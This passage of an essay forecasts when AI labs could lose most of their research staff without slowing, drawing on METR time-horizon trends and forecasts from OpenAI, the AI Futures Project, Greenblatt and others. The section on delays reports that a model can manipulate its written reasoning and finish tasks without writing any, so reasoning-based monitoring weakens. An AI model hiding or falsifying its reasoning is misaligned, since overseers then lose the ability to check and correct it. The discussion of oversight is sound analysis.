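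A lab could also reach parity through the volume of its AI labour. For example, a lab might have 30 times as much AI labour as human labour, but with AI only 1% as efficient as humans at half of the research. Its AI alone would roughly match its staff alone, yet losing nine-tenths of the staff would cut the lab's pace to 68% of its previous level.

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is a stricter version of parity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. If that human team could do three times as much as the lab's actual staff, and AI could do any task, the resignation would slow the lab by about 9%. This milestone could therefore fall close to the threshold.

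It is harder to tell how much staff would still matter to the pace of research if OpenAI builds its "automated AI researcher". According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Agents have shown the least sign of mastering the first of these tasks, so a system that set questions well would remove the main reason to expect a stall. But it could still need a lot of supervision.

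Full automation means no research task needs a person. A lab that reached it would be past the threshold as long as it ran the equivalent of about 2.5 times its former staff in AI workers.

### The latest dates

| Forecaster | Issued | Milestone | Date | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | Same date in autumn 2025 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2026, with data to August | Automation of research projects that take months | Mid-2028, tentatively | None |
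| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Automated Coder | About April 2030 | None given |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | AI R&D parity | About April 2031 | None given |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Kokotajlo in August: 50% chance before 2029 |

OpenAI's date is a target, which a company may set to motivate staff and investors. But OpenAI said in September that it had met the first half of the plan, the research intern, on time. Chan and colleagues got their date by extending recent trends. They add that we should take even full automation within the next few years seriously.

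The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts most often. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier. He had come to think that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

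By August the group had lost some confidence in that method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate that, though their forecast dates barely changed.

The dates moved a lot in November, mainly because METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, has a median of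 February 2027. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Most of these methods rely on evidence from one company, much of it redacted, so they are less independent than they look. If the true rate is at the bottom of METR's range, the group would have to reverse much of its November revision.

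In an April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that if AI really had made Anthropic's staff work as if they were four times as fast, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from 4 years to about 1.3, and his median for parity from 5 years to about 2.5. METR's finding implies a factor of about 3.5 by his own rule, which is close to that condition. Counted from October 2026, when METR finished its work, the shorter estimates give early 2028 for the Automated Coder and spring 2029 for parity. These dates are an inference from his April post, and his other views may have changed since.

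Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a larger gain from the same report, starting from AI doubling overall progress. Larger training runs contribute part of that progress, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. New improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. At that figure, a lab that lost nine-tenths of its staff would keep 97% of its old pace in the best case, compared with 90% for a factor of 3.5. The worst case would still be 52%.

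Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects other reactions from November. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Neither prediction is about a lab's need for staff, though superintelligence would presumably end that need.

Forecasting panels ask narrower questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports forecasts from LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The panel's most relevant question is about the time horizon at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

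### Extending METR's trend

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, the time to reach any longer horizon is:

months needed = 3.6 × log₂(target in hours / 27)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long as 27 hours. Reaching it takes 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months, which gives a date around September 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or just over 22 months, which gives a date around October 2028. Chan and colleagues' date of mid-2028 for projects that take months falls between the two.

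The doubling rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would shift the 2,000-hour date by about two months. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present rate, that would move both dates by about four months.

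Increasing the length of tasks AI can do by the same factor may be harder at some lengths than at others, though. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes the early part of the trend a poor guide to the future. The recent part is less affected, because the best models had already reached tasks of about an hour by March 2025.

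Even an accurate trend wouldn't establish when staff will stop mattering to the pace, because a model with a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate still fails half of month-long tasks. According to Todd, the horizon at an 80% success rate was on course to reach about six hours by the end of 2026. If it doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, it will reach a working month around June 2028, nine months after the 50% horizon does.

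The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, and many of a lab's tasks are vaguer. Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI themselves, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by the models' benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw on real work and 41 times as long as the one Google saw. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam also found that the gap was growing. Researchers may give agents messy tasks with poor instructions, which would make the models look worse than they are, but a lab that had lost its staff would also have many messy tasks.

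METR's main measure doesn't test whether a model can choose what to work on. METR also tried some tasks that need judgement, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

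If we ignore these problems, we can date the threshold using Tadepalli's estimate that each doubling automates 60% of the remaining human-only work (30% on pessimistic assumptions). The table uses the 3.5% limit for a lab with 30 times as much AI labour as human labour.

| Human-only share in November 2026 | Date it reaches 3.5%, at 60% per doubling | Date it reaches 3.5%, at 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
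| 20% | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| 70% | November 2027 | May 2029 |

The two-year spread in these dates comes only from uncertainty about the starting share and the rate. It leaves out the possibility that some tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. If deciding what to study is such a task and takes up 5% of researchers' time, the share would stop falling at 5% and would not reach the threshold until AI learned to do it.

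### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

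| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

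Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate midway between the old one and the new one, but the faster rate continued.

This record is a reason to move cautious forecasts, such as Greenblatt's in April, to earlier dates. It's a weaker reason to move the November forecasts, since those already assume rapid acceleration. *AI 2027*, the most aggressive well-known scenario of 2025, described how AI might come to automate its own research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. But by November, their group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead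 of the scenario.

Forecasters can also overreact to a single result. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous model's. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. METR had changed the tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the original median looks good.

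None of these questions measured whether an organisation could do without people. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. If organisations keep handing over less work to AI than it can do, capability forecasts will put the threshold too early.

### What could delay the threshold

The last few per cent of research may be much harder to automate than the rest, because the results can take a long time to check. It may take a year to learn whether a lab funded the right research direction, and other events will have affected the outcome by then. Labs can't easily turn such decisions into thousands of practice problems for AI.

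Labs may also keep people involved for safety. People can check whether an agent is misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that this check was becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that OpenAI's Astra model can manipulate its written reasoning, and that models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, the scarce people would be those who can tell whether an automated lab is still doing what its owners want.

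A lab could drop its own rule that a person must approve each large training run, as it could drop human code review, but not if the rule were law. Pachocki wants the labs' voluntary safety policies to become compulsory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them. Under such rules, losing the staff who approve training runs would slow a lab even if its agents were better researchers than the people who left.

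A general slowdown in AI development would also delay the point at which staff stop mattering to the pace of research, because the necessary models would arrive later. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no large deliberate slowdown, but Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. OpenAI and Anthropic have both already paused or postponed some training.

### What could bring it forward

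In the task model, a large AI workforce can make up for low fallback quality, so a lab might cross the threshold by running far more agents, even if people were still better at the same tasks.

This only works if making many attempts, most of them poor, produces a good one, and METR's test is evidence against that. If one AI-designed evaluation in ten had been useful, a lab could have commissioned a hundred and looked for the good ones. None was useful, so it isn't clear that making more would have helped. But METR tested public models, and labs use stronger models internally before releasing them. For the same reason, a forecast based on public models may give a date that is a few months too late for the lab that built them.

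A shortage of computing power would also make staff matter less, but it wouldn't change the date much. If labour has a weight of one-third, the human-only share has to fall to about 4.8% instead of 3.5%, and at Tadepalli's rates a lab would get there one to three months sooner. The evidence for an extreme shortage has also weakened. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace, computing power can't have been a strict limit on research. He still thinks it could become one later, when labs have much more AI labour.

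### Losing nine-tenths and losing everyone

A lab could become able to lose a random 90% of its staff with little slowdown long before it could lose all of them with as little effect. The remaining 10% can spend all their time on the few tasks that AI can't do well. If nobody remained, those tasks would depend entirely on AI.

In the lab with 30 times as much AI labour as human labour, the human-only share would have to fall well below 3.5% before all the staff could leave without much effect on the pace, unless AI is a decent substitute for them. The last column of the table shows how much longer that would take at METR's doubling rate, for both of Tadepalli's estimates.

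| How well AI does the human tasks, relative to people | Human-only share at which losing everyone costs 10% | Wait after the share reaches 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any share | None |
| 1% | 1.6% | 3 to 8 months |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 8 to 21 months |
| Not at all | Zero | Until AI can do every task |

The milestones mostly describe a lab with no researchers at all, so forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher or of full automation are closer to the later of the two dates. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a lab with plenty of AI labour might be able to lose 90% of its staff some months before that milestone without much delay to its research.

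The gap could be far wider in practice because some of the work people do depends on their authority rather than their skill. A tenth of a large staff could still approve training runs, answer to a regulator, sign contracts and decide how to respond when a monitoring system raises an alarm. If the law requires a person for any of these, a lab with no people has to stop, however good its AI is.
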